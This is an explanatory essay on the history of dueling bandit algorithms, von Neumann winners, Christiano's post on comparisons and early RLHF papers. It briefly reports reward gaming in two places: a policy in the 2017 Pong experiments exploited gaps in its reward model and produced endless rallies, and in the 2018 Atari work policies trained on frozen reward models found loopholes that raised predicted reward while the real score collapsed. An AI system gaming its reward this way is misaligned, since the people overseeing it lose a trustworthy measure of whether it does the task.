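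When there is no Condorcet winner, the method looks for the option that beats the most others. In that general case, its regret grows as *K*² log *T*. With a Condorcet winner, it grows as *K* log *T* + *K*² log log *T*, where log log *T* rises only from 2.6 to 3.0 as *T* goes from a million to a billion. Wu and Liu measure regret by how many other options each choice beats, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In their experiments on artificial and real data, the method had lower regret than existing algorithms, including those in the RUCB family.

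| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Settings needed in advance | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Complete order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | *T* | *K* log *T* / gap |
| Beat the Mean | Complete order, transitivity relaxed by γ, triangle inequality | *T* and γ | γ⁷ *K* log *T* / gap |
| RUCB | Condorcet winner | α | *K* log *T* |
| Double Thompson Sampling | No exact ties | α | *K*² log *T*, or *K* log *T* + *K*² log log *T* with a Condorcet winner |

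### Playing duels with ordinary bandit algorithms

Each of these algorithms needed its own proof, although researchers had been developing ordinary bandit algorithms since the 1950s. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, showed how to reuse that work. They assume that each option has a hidden value between 0 and 1 and that, on average, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the values:

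P(right beats left) = (1 + value of right − value of left) / 2

Suppose the left-hand option always has a value of 0.7. A right-hand option with a value of 0.8 wins 55% of the time, one with a value of 0.7 wins 50%, and one with a value of 0.2 wins 25%. An ordinary bandit algorithm can, without modification, choose the right-hand option and receive a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average reward rises linearly with the right-hand option's hidden value, so learning to win duels is the same as learning to pick valuable options.

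The left option also has to improve, or one option in every duel will stay bad. But if it changes while the algorithm is learning, the same option on the right earns different rewards at different times, and the usual guarantees no longer apply. Ailon and colleagues proposed three solutions.

Doubler divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last. In each period, the left option is drawn at random from all the right options played in the previous period, so its average quality stays constant within the period. The ordinary algorithm restarts each period against stronger left options. If the ordinary algorithm's regret is at most *c* log *T*, Doubler's is at most *c* (log *T*)².

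MultiSBM removes the extra logarithm when the list of options is finite. It runs *K* copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one for each possible left option, so each copy always chooses against the same opponent. After every duel, the right option becomes the next left option. As the choices on the right improve, so do the opponents, and the copy that faces the best option is soon used in most duels. For large enough *T*, the regret is comparable to that of UCB on an ordinary bandit problem with the same options.

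Sparring, the simplest of the three methods, uses two ordinary bandit algorithms. One picks the left option and the other picks the right. The algorithm whose option wins the duel gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Ailon and colleagues tested all three methods, along with Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, on problems with six options. They ran each method 400 times for up to 32,000 steps on 15 artificial settings and the arXiv results from 2011. Sparring had the lowest regret in every setting. However, they could only conjecture a regret bound for it, because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing, and they could not rule out cases where both get stuck on poor options.

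The main proofs require the straight-line formula above, so they don't cover the Bradley-Terry model, although the experiments included its logistic curve. In theory, the reduction helps most with large sets of related options. If each option is a list of numbers and its value is a weighted sum of them, an ordinary bandit algorithm can learn about many options from a few trials, and Doubler can do the same with duels. Its regret then grows roughly as √*T*, compared with *T*^(3/4) for dueling bandit gradient descent, but the √*T* result requires narrower assumptions.

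### What a comparison costs a laboratory

When a search engine interleaves B and C, a user with a real question gets worse results than A would have given, and regret measures that loss. In RLHF, a laboratory pays a contractor about as much to compare two bad summaries as to compare two good ones. The comparisons are training data, and the aim is to train a good final policy with as few of them as possible.

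Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish regret from sample complexity, which is the number of comparisons an algorithm makes before it stops and names a winner. Sample complexity counts every duel equally, which matches a laboratory that pays the same to compare any pair. In the example with A, B and C, B against C adds the most regret of any duel between two different options. A against A adds no regret, but a laboratory would still have to pay for that comparison and would learn nothing from it.

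This difference affects the design of algorithms. Yue and colleagues discuss an older tournament method that is efficient when all comparisons count equally. Suppose three poor options lose to the best one almost every time, but differ from each other by only one percentage point. A tournament that starts with these three needs on the order of 10,000 duels to find the best of them, and each duel adds nearly 1 to the strong regret. In a laboratory, these duels would be no worse than any other comparisons. Interleaved Filter tries to drop bad options after as few duels as possible, so most of its comparisons involve only a few options.

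A laboratory can also accept a higher risk of choosing wrongly. Interleaved Filter has to keep the chance of error very low because a wrong choice may worsen the results of each of *T* queries. By the formula for the margin, accepting a 5% chance of error with three options and a million queries would cut the number of duels by about two-thirds. A bad choice still matters to a laboratory, but the laboratory can test the finished model before release and train it again.

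So a laboratory had good reason to ignore the regret bounds, but the theory also addressed how to find the best option. In 2011, six years before OpenAI and DeepMind's paper on RLHF, Beat the Mean came with a second version that counts every comparison equally and stops when it has found an option close enough to the best, with a chosen level of confidence. Most regret algorithms of the time also had a separate search phase, which anyone who only wanted the best option could have run on its own. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that this design makes the two goals less distinct, because a limit on the number of comparisons in the search also limits its regret.

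The size of the problem is a better explanation. For ten options with γ = 1, the 2011 version may need over three million comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an option that loses to the best no more than 55% of the time. OpenAI released fewer than 65,000 comparisons with its 2020 work on summarization. The guarantee is very cautious because it covers the worst case; 400 comparisons are enough to estimate one option's chance of beating another to within about five percentage points. But even a much tighter guarantee would cover only ten options, and a language model can write far more answers than anyone could compare.

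Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean, RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling treat the options as separate items and cannot use similarities between them, so comparing two summaries of one post does not help them choose between summaries of another. A reward model, like the ranking SVM, generalizes to items that nobody has compared. Doubler can use similarities between options, but only if it is built on an ordinary bandit algorithm that does so, and its guarantees concern regret.

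RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling choose the next pair according to which results are still uncertain, rather than at random, and this idea would still have been useful to a laboratory. It can reduce the number of paid labels as well as regret, and it doesn't require a short list of options if a reward model can estimate its own uncertainty. The difference in costs explains why laboratories could do without the bounds, but it is no reason to ignore which pairs they compare.

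## Preference cycles: contextual dueling bandits and Christiano's post on comparisons

RUCB needs one option that beats all the others, and when preferences run in a circle there may not be one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that without numerical rewards, it is much less obvious what "best option" means. In the mid-2010s, a paper on dueling bandits by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Amsterdam proposed picking at random, in proportions that no single option can beat. A blog post from the same period gave the same answer. It was by Paul Christiano, later the lead author of OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 paper on RLHF. If he took the answer from the bandit researchers, his post would directly link the search literature to the 2017 experiments.

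### How consistent people produce a cycle

Suppose that a third of the people who search for "jaguar" want the animal, a third want the car and a third want the football team. The search engine has three ranking functions, and each group has its own order of preference:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | A | B | C |
| Car | B | C | A |
| Football | C | A | B |

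Even when every user's preferences are consistent, two-thirds of users can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in an 18th-century study of voting, and the Condorcet winner is named after him.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, argue that such cases are too common to assume away. They drew random sets from 136 rankers in a public Microsoft dataset and simulated users who wanted general information about a broad topic. The share of sets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the sets grew. Zoghi, a co-author, had found one in nearly all sets when he and his colleagues introduced RUCB. The simulated users may explain some of the difference. An earlier experiment of this kind used idealized users who examine every result, and Dudík and colleagues consider theirs more realistic.

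### A mixture that nothing beats

Now take a less even cycle, in which A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Whichever option the search engine settles on, most users would prefer one of the others. But if it shows A a third of the time, B a sixth of the time and C half the time, no option beats this mixture more than half the time:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
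|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| ⅓ A, ⅙ B, ½ C | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Each figure in the bottom row is a weighted average of the three above it:

- Against A: ⅓ × 50% + ⅙ × 20% + ½ × 60% = 50%
- Against B: ⅓ × 80% + ⅙ × 50% + ½ × 30% = 50%
- Against C: ⅓ × 40% + ⅙ × 70% + ½ × 50% = 50%

The weights depend on how far each match is from an even split, which is 30 points for A over B, 20 for B over C and 10 for C over A. Against A, the mixture loses 30 points when it plays B and gains 10 when it plays C, so it breaks even if it plays C three times as often as B. Against B, it gains 30 when it plays A and loses 20 when it plays C, so it breaks even if it plays A two-thirds as often as C. The ratio of A to B to C is therefore 2:1:3. Each option's weight depends on the match between the other two. If A beat B by more,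 C would get more weight, because C beats A.

If everyone had a consistent order, like the three groups of jaguar searchers, the three percentages could add up to at most 200, because each person could hold at most two of the three preferences in this cycle. Here they add up to 210, so some people's own judgments must be inconsistent.

Dudík and colleagues call a mixture like this a von Neumann winner. They measure each duel on a scale from −1 to 1, where P(*a*, *b*) is the chance that *a* wins minus the chance that it loses, so P(A, B) is 0.6. The weights *w* form a von Neumann winner if, for every option *b*:

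Sum over all options *a* of *w*(*a*) × P(*a*, *b*) ≥ 0

At least one such mixture always exists. The proof treats a duel as a game in which two players each choose an option without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose option loses the duel loses a point to the other. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that every game of this kind, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, has a value. The first player has a mixture that gains at least that value on average, and the second has a mixture that stops the first from gaining more. In a duel, both players have the same options and the same chances, so the value is zero. The first player's mixture therefore at least breaks even on average against every option, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only von Neumann winner is the mixture that always chooses it.

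The mixture could in principle include every option, which would make it awkward to use. Dudík and colleagues computed it for more than a million sets of preferences from the Microsoft data. It never included more than five options, and in the vast majority of cases it included one or three.

### What a single score would report

A ranks first both by average win rate, at 60%, and under the Bradley-Terry model. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives A a score about 0.41 higher than B's and C's, which implies that A beats each of them 60% of the time and that B and C are even. The model therefore wrongly predicts that A usually beats C. A system that maximized this score would always choose A, although 60% of people would prefer C to A.

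The scores also depend on which comparisons people make. If they compared A with C four times as often as the other pairs, C would get the highest score, even if no one's preferences changed.

Voting theorists call the option with the highest average win rate against random opponents the Borda winner, and the option that beats the most opponents the Copeland winner. Dudík and colleagues object that adding identical copies of an option can change either winner. In the cycle above, adding two copies of C gives B three opponents that it usually beats. B's average rises to 57.5% while A's falls to 50%, which makes B the Borda winner. In the von Neumann winner, the three copies of C share C's weight of one half, and the weights of A and B stay the same.

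The definitions can disagree completely. In a five-option example by Dudík and colleagues, one option beats three of its four rivals and has the best average, but gets no weight in the von Neumann winner. An equal mixture of three of the others beats it about 51.7% of the time. The best average suits someone who expects random opponents, while the von Neumann winner suits someone who wants to rule out any replacement that most people would prefer. Such conflicts were rare in the Microsoft data, where the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of cases.

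### Context and policies

If the search engine could tell which group each jaguar searcher belonged to, it could avoid the first cycle by giving everyone their first choice. The context is the information that the learner sees before choosing, such as a user's earlier searches, and a policy can use it. If clicks followed the preferences in the table, the policy that uses the group would beat "always show A" 83% of the time, tying among people who want the animal and winning among everyone else.

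In a contextual dueling bandit problem, the learner sees a context, picks two options, and learns which one won. Dudík and colleagues reduce this to the ordinary problem by treating each policy as a single option. To compare two policies, *π* and *ρ*, one draws a random context *x*, lets each policy choose, and holds a duel between the choices. The expected result is:

M(*π*, *ρ*) = the average of P(*π*(*x*), *ρ*(*x*)) over all contexts

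M is another table of duels, so it also has a von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of policies. A mixture may still be necessary, because people in the same context can disagree and the available policies may be too simple to use the context well.

The table is usually enormous. Three options and only ten kinds of context already give 59,049 possible policies. RUCB could treat each policy as a separate option, but its regret would grow at least in proportion to the number of policies.

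### Three algorithms and their guarantees

The first algorithm builds on Sparring, for which Ailon and colleagues had conjectured a regret bound but not proved it. Dudík and colleagues proved one by running two copies of the bandit algorithm Exp4.P against each other. Exp4.P's guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the rewards, so it still applies when the opponent changes. After each duel, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1.

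To define regret when there may be no best option, Dudík and colleagues compare both choices in every duel with what the best single policy would have chosen, judged after the fact. With *K* options, *T* duels and *N* policies, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most proportional to:

√(*K* *T* ln(*N* / δ))

Halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many duels, compared with 16 times for dueling bandit gradient descent. The bound depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand policies to a million raises it by at most about 40%. The guarantee holds even if an adversary sets people's preferences. But the algorithm's running time and memory grow in proportion to the number of policies, which makes it impractical for large sets of policies.

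The other two algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, avoid this by collecting all their data first. The learner holds duels between options chosen completely at random. There are *K*² ways to fill the two places, so the learner multiplies each result by *K*² and counts every pair it did not try as zero. These estimates are right on average, for the same reason that inverse propensity weighting works for clicks. They also show how any two policies would fare against each other, even if neither has ever been in use. The number of duels needed is proportional to:

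(*K*² / ε²) × ln(*N* / δ)

Here ε sets the accuracy. If ε is 0.1, the resulting mixture wins at least 45% of the time against every policy.

The learner then has to find the mixture without listing every policy. Dudík and colleagues assume it has a classification program that takes the loss of each option in each context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. In SparringFPL, two players repeatedly use this program to choose the policy that would have done best against the opponent's past choices, with random noise added. The result is an equal mixture of all the policies one player chose. ProjectedGD keeps a single mixture, finds the policy that does best against it, and shifts the mixture slightly to counter that policy.

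Both methods need far more computation than data. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 170,000 duels for ten options, a million policies, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. SparringFPL would then run the classification program about 170 billion times, and ProjectedGD about a trillion times. Dudík and colleagues proved these guarantees but did not test the algorithms in experiments. The regret of both methods grows as *T*^(2/3), faster than the √*T* of the first algorithm. A later paper, *Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability*, gives a method with both the best growth rate and a manageable running time, provided that the true preferences belong to a known family of functions.

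Dudík and colleagues defend random comparisons on practical grounds. They accept that choosing pairs based on earlier results usually works better, but say that large companies often lack the systems to do it. A lab that buys a batch of human comparisons and then trains on them is in a similar position, so this part of the paper fits RLHF better than most of the earlier theory.

### Christiano's answer to the same problem

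Christiano came to comparisons through a different problem, how to train an AI system on a person's approval of its actions, which he discussed in a series of posts on AI control. His post on comparisons survives in an undated copy, *Optimizing with comparisons*, on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. When he imagined rating actions himself, giving one a score between 0 and 1 felt very hard, because the right score depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done. Saying which of two actions was better felt much easier.

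Christiano also argued that a system has no incentive to make small improvements unless its scores respond to small differences, but scores that sensitive are hard to keep consistent from one judgment to the next. He added that noise in the separate scores causes errors that a direct comparison would avoid.

Christiano describes each comparison with a function C(*a*, *a*′) between −1 and 1, which is positive if *a* is better and changes sign if the two actions are swapped. To train a system, one can draw two actions from it, compare them, and adjust the system to make the first do better while treating the second as fixed. The goal of this training is clear when preferences are consistent, but they may contain cycles, so he treats C as the payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. He writes that if training converges, it converges to the game's minimax equilibrium, where neither player can do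 better by changing strategy.

This is mathematically the same as a von Neumann winner. For the cycle of A, B and C, his equilibrium also has weights of a third, a sixth and a half.

The condition that training settles down matters because training may not settle when preferences form a cycle. If the system always chooses A, the best reply is C. Once it moves to C, the best reply is B, and then A again. Dudík and colleagues address this by averaging over everything the learner chose during training, and they prove that this average is close to a von Neumann winner. Christiano gives no comparable proof and does not discuss how many human judgments the process would need.

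He is also more cautious about the answer itself. He thinks the equilibrium is the only solution that could be sensible, but that this alone does not make it sensible. It reassures him that no alternative reliably outperforms any action in the mixture. In the cycle, for example, C beats A, but A wins 80% of the time against B, while C wins only 30%.

The application Christiano thought most important was training one model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, then using its predictions to train an "actor" that produces the outputs. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* has no counterpart to this. He expected it to work much better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs would be bad. The two stages closely resemble the second and third steps of RLHF, although his model judges two outputs together instead of scoring each one.

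### Which came first

Dudík and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in February 2015 and presented it that July at the Conference on Learning Theory in Paris. The date of Christiano's original post is uncertain. The Arbital version is one of 41 posts copied from his blog. Another copy, *Reward engineering*, dates from January 24, 2016, and Christiano last updated the index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on February 2. The post on comparisons was therefore probably online by early 2016, a year after the preprint, but he could have written it well before then.

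So Christiano may have written the post before or after seeing the paper. An early date for the post would rule out this paper as the source of the game-theoretic answer, but earlier work on dueling bandits could still have influenced him, since Yue and Joachims had introduced the problem in 2009.

### Borrowing or independent discovery

Christiano cites no bandit research in the post and uses none of the field's vocabulary, such as duels, regret or Condorcet winners. He does cite a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng when he discusses imitation, so he named technical work at least when discussing a specific algorithm. But blog posts rarely have full citations, so the omission is only weak evidence that he did not know of the bandit papers.

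His training makes it plausible that he did. Filan (2021) says in an interview introduction that Christiano completed a PhD in 2017 in learning theory, the study of what algorithms can provably learn and how much data they need. He was still a student in the field when Dudík and colleagues presented their paper at one of its conferences. However, researchers in this field commonly learn von Neumann's theorem and how to use learning algorithms to solve games, and someone who knew both would need little else to reach the answer in the post.

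Dudík and colleagues and Christiano both use a scale from −1 to 1, but this is little evidence of borrowing, because it is natural to use payoffs that add up to zero in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Dudík and colleagues note that other bandit papers usually describe duels by their win probabilities, and say they changed the scale to simplify the mathematics.

The answer is much older than either text. In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences, researchers call the same mixture a maximal lottery. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn rediscovered it and studied it in detail in 1984. Dudík and colleagues presented the von Neumann winner as a new concept and cited no earlier source for it, although they cited a paper on voting methods for the problem of identical copies. They seem to have reached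 it independently, much as Bradley and Terry did with Zermelo's model.

If several groups who started from votes or duels had the same idea, Christiano could easily have had it too, and he gives his own reasons for every step. It is therefore more likely that he found the idea independently, although the uncertain date and his training mean he may have been influenced by something he did not mention. He also had a reason, independent of search, to prefer comparisons, since the post presents the difficulty of scoring as something he noticed by imagining the task.

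### The single score of 2017

Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind dropped the game when they put the idea into practice in 2017. Their reward model gave each option its own score and predicted people's choices from the difference between the scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A predictor that takes both options as input, like the one in the post, could learn that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. Separate scores cannot represent that cycle, however large the network that produces them.

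Scores are simpler to use because standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a numerical reward and need no opponent. Lambert traces the justification for a single reward to a theorem that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, including transitivity, chooses as if maximizing one number. Lambert objects that the preferences people express in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions, and that cycles can appear when the choices are complex. For simple tasks where most people agree on what is better, using a single score may lose little information. In 2023, researchers returned to the game formulation with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model toward the equilibrium that Christiano had recommended.

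## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017)

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a practical way to train neural networks from people's comparisons. They intended it for tasks that people can judge but cannot easily specify. For example, nobody knows how to write a reward function for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt may reward unwanted behavior. Demonstrations don't always help either, because a person can't easily show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. But most people can watch two attempts at such a task and pick the better one.

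### Learning a reward from short clips

The system had two parts, a policy and a reward model, both neural networks. Three processes ran at once:

1. The policy controlled a simulated robot or played a video game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips of this behavior, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell".
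3. The reward model trained on the answers so far. A tie counted as half a win for each clip, and the system dropped any pair that the person could not judge.

The person judges a whole clip, but the reward model gives a reward to every moment in it. With S(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards in clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is:

P = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)))

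This is the Bradley-Terry model with the summed rewards as scores. A clip from one of the video games lasts 25 steps. If the reward averages 0.10 per step in A and 0.06 in B, the sums are 2.5 and 1.5, and the predicted chance that A wins is 73%. The data doesn't record which moment decided a comparison. But in the table-tennis game Pong, clips in which the ball gets past the opponent tend to win regardless of what else happens, so the reward model fits the comparisons best by giving that moment a high reward.

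People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to:

0.9 × P + 0.05

The 73% becomes 71%, and the prediction can't exceed 95%, however large the gap. The change matters most for wrong answers. Suppose the model scores one clip 10 points higher than the other, and the person picks the lower-scoring clip. Without the correction, the loss is about 10 and its slope is close to its maximum of 1. With the correction, the loss is about 3 and the slope is below 0.001, so the stray answer barely affects the network. RankNet did not include this correction.

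The researchers also removed clues to the goal from the simulations. They blacked out the score on the game screen, and they stopped ending a robot's run when it fell over, because that would have revealed that falling is bad.

### What the comparisons taught

The tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven games for the Atari, a home console from the 1970s. Each has a reward function, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure its performance. They then trained three behaviors that had no reward function.

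| Task | Comparisons by people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Close on some games, better on one, well short on others |
| A hopping robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

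Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of human time. It is the most persuasive result because it is hard to see how to write a reward function for it. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each task had only one run with human feedback, and the researchers themselves supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviors.

Contractors made the rest of the comparisons, following written instructions. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they had to prefer whichever robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only if that didn't decide the comparison. Their answers therefore partly reflected the researchers' idea of the task, whereas Joachims's search users had their own purposes. On Ant, the contractors' answers worked better than those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, apparently because of the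 instruction about standing upright. In the racing game Enduro, contractors gave credit for any progress toward overtaking a car, and the policy did better than one trained on the game's own score. Human feedback failed on Q\*bert, where the policy never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores. Carterette and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about search results nine years earlier. In the 2017 experiments, comparisons also helped on some tasks when a program replaced the human judges. The program supplied either the exact total reward of each clip or only the winner of each pair. On the robot tasks, learning from winners worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact totals were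 hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither method was consistently better.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

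### Choosing which pairs to show

The choice of pairs is the part of the method closest to dueling bandits. The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of people's answers, and averaged their rewards to train the policy. To choose new comparisons, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winners, and showed people the pairs for which the predictions differed most. A pair is worth showing if the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but not if all three give it 50%, because the predictions are then identical even though the outcome is just as uncertain.

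This rule often failed to help. Christiano and colleagues compared it with choosing pairs at random and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues dropped it in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) because it did no better than random choice and slowed down the training of the reward model.

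RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling also look for uncertain pairs, but they concentrate on pairs that could change which option is best. The 2017 rule didn't, so it could pick two terrible clips whenever the models disagreed about them. Riad Akrour, one of the researchers who introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, makes this criticism in his lecture slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024). He argues that the rule explores too much, because the aim is to find a good policy, not to predict every comparison accurately. He points to a 2024 method that picks pairs at random from the policy's most recent behavior, uses a single reward model, and still outperforms earlier methods. The 2017 failure is therefore evidence against one rule for choosing pairs, but it doesn't show whether a rule closer to those of the bandit algorithms would have done better.

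Christiano and colleagues wrote that reducing the number of comparisons further already brought diminishing returns, because their cost was close to that of computing. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one game cost about $25.

### What the reference list credits

The 2017 paper cites more than forty works, mostly on reinforcement learning and robotics. Christiano and colleagues credit Bradley and Terry for the preference formula, along with the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. They also compare the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the game points. They list ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or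 rankings. They do not cite Joachims, Yue, RankNet, or any paper on dueling bandits.

OpenAI attributed this formula to statistics and psychology in 2017, so RankNet is an unlikely source for the loss function OpenAI used in its 2020 work on summarization.

The missing search papers are much weaker evidence, because the list also omits Christiano's own earlier post on comparisons. He could also have left out a bandit paper he had read.

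The framing resembles Yue and Joachims's, but Christiano and colleagues supported each part of it with their own reasoning or a source outside search research. They drew on their own observation that scoring is difficult, and they cited work on robots by Christian Daniel and colleagues for choosing pairs by uncertainty. They credited the use of short clips to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues, who had tested the idea only on simulated answers.

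Joachims's method compares items only within a query, but the 2017 method has no such restriction. The two clips usually began in different situations, and the researchers told contractors to ignore how the player had got there. Someone adapting a search method would probably have kept the shared starting point where possible, although the researchers had a practical reason not to, since they did not assume that they could reset a simulation to any situation.

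### The route through Akrour's robots

Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" two papers by Akrour and his co-authors, from 2012 and 2014. If research on search influenced the 2017 system indirectly, it most likely did so through these papers. Both build on Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), which was about training swarms of small robots.

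The 2011 method repeated four steps. A robot demonstrated a behavior, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, an algorithm fitted a scoring function to the rankings, and the robot searched for a new behavior that scored well and differed from those it had tried. The researchers described each behavior by the share of time the robot spent in different states, where a state was a cluster of similar sensor and motor readings. For example, if facing a wall has a weight of −1 and being on open floor has a weight of +1, a robot that spends 70% of its time facing a wall and 30% on open floor scores −0.4, while one that spends 20% and 80% scores 0.6.

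Akrour and his co-authors found the weights with Joachims's ranking SVM, using his SVMrank software. Their constraints have the same form as his, with behaviors in place of web pages, and a gap of 1 like the one in the example satisfies them exactly. They wrote that learning to rank and a family of methods called energy-based learning had inspired their approach. They cited Joachims's 2005 and 2006 papers on training SVMs, but not his 2002 paper on clicks.

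In their experiments with a simulated robot and a simulated expert, the scoring function reduced the number of behaviors the expert had to judge. In a maze, the robot reached the goal after demonstrating 39 behaviors to the expert, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate directly. Christiano and colleagues later made the same argument for a reward model on a much larger scale, estimating that it reduced the need for human feedback about a thousandfold.

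Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept the ranking SVM and also used it to choose what the expert should see next. For each candidate behavior, the algorithm fits the SVM twice, once assuming the expert prefers the candidate to the best behavior so far and once assuming the opposite. It scores the candidate with the first set of weights and the best behavior so far with the second, then adds the two scores, counting more heavily the one whose assumption better fits the earlier rankings. The expert sees the candidate with the highest total. This rule favors behaviors that would be very good if the expert liked them. It came from Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier's research on recommender systems, not from dueling bandits, which the 2012 paper doesn't mention. On two small simulated problems, about 15 rankings were enough to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

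*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) refers to the dueling bandit framework by name and describes Yue and Joachims's 2009 algorithm, including the altered copies of the ranker and the use of interleaving. It also discusses a 2013 paper that Joachims wrote with Ashesh Jain and Ashutosh Saxena, in which people taught robot arms by ranking or correcting their movements. So Joachims was working on robots and preferences four years before OpenAI and DeepMind's paper. On their conference poster, Akrour and colleagues put his work on information retrieval next to the robotics papers, as examples of the same trend.

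So a chain of citations links the 2017 paper, through the 2014 paper, to the first paper on dueling bandits, but there is no sign that the later papers took an idea from the earlier ones. In 2014, Akrour and his co-authors replaced the ranking SVM with a probability distribution over possible weights, but they still chose behaviors by the recommender-system rule. They used neither Yue and Joachims's random steps nor their regret analysis. Christiano and colleagues didn't use the 2014 paper's model of human error, in which people make mistakes only when two behaviors are close in value. They assumed that a tenth of answers are random, however obvious the choice.

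| Paper | How comparisons became scores | How the system chose comparisons | Search research in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Ranking SVM | High score plus novelty | Joachims on training SVMs |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Ranking SVM | Recommender-system rule | Joachims on training SVMs |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Distribution over weights | Recommender-system rule | Dueling bandits, interleaving, later work by Joachims |
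| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Bradley-Terry model and neural networks | Disagreement among three models | None |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Bradley-Terry model and a neural network | Random | None |

The case for learning to rank is stronger. Akrour and his co-authors took a specific method from it, fitting a scoring function to comparisons, and credited the source. Christiano and colleagues kept that step and credited Akrour, but replaced the SVM with neural networks. Through Akrour, they inherited a general idea from Joachims's work on training rankers, but not the use of clicks or dueling bandits.

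Even this influence is partial. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, already learned a reward and then trained a policy on it. It also scored a behavior by adding up the value of each moment, which has no counterpart in scoring a web page. Christiano's post, which mentioned neither Akrour nor ranking, had described a model that predicts comparisons.

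Akrour's later account fits this reading. In his 2024 slides, he puts his 2014 method and the 2017 system in the same category, because both turn preferences into rewards and then train on those rewards. He lists dueling bandits, preference elicitation and Bayesian optimization among the fields with similar questions about what to show the user, but he doesn't present dueling bandits as a source of either system. He knows the 2014 work first-hand, but he did not help build the 2017 system.

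### Two papers from 2018

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind continued the work without drawing on the search literature. They combined comparisons with demonstrations by an expert player. The policy first learned to imitate the expert, then improved by training on a reward model. With up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them made by a program instead of people, the method beat pure imitation on seven of nine Atari games and the human expert on two.

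To test what happens when people stop supplying comparisons, the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In three games, the policy found loopholes, so its predicted reward rose while its actual score collapsed. When comparisons kept arriving during training, annotators could mark such tricks as bad as soon as they became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

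Ibarz and colleagues again credit Bradley and Terry for the preference formula and compare the rewards to Elo ratings. They cite Akrour's 2012 paper but not the 2014 one that discusses dueling bandits. Their paper uses "dueling" to refer to a neural network design that estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. This use is unrelated to comparing options, so a keyword search would give a false match.

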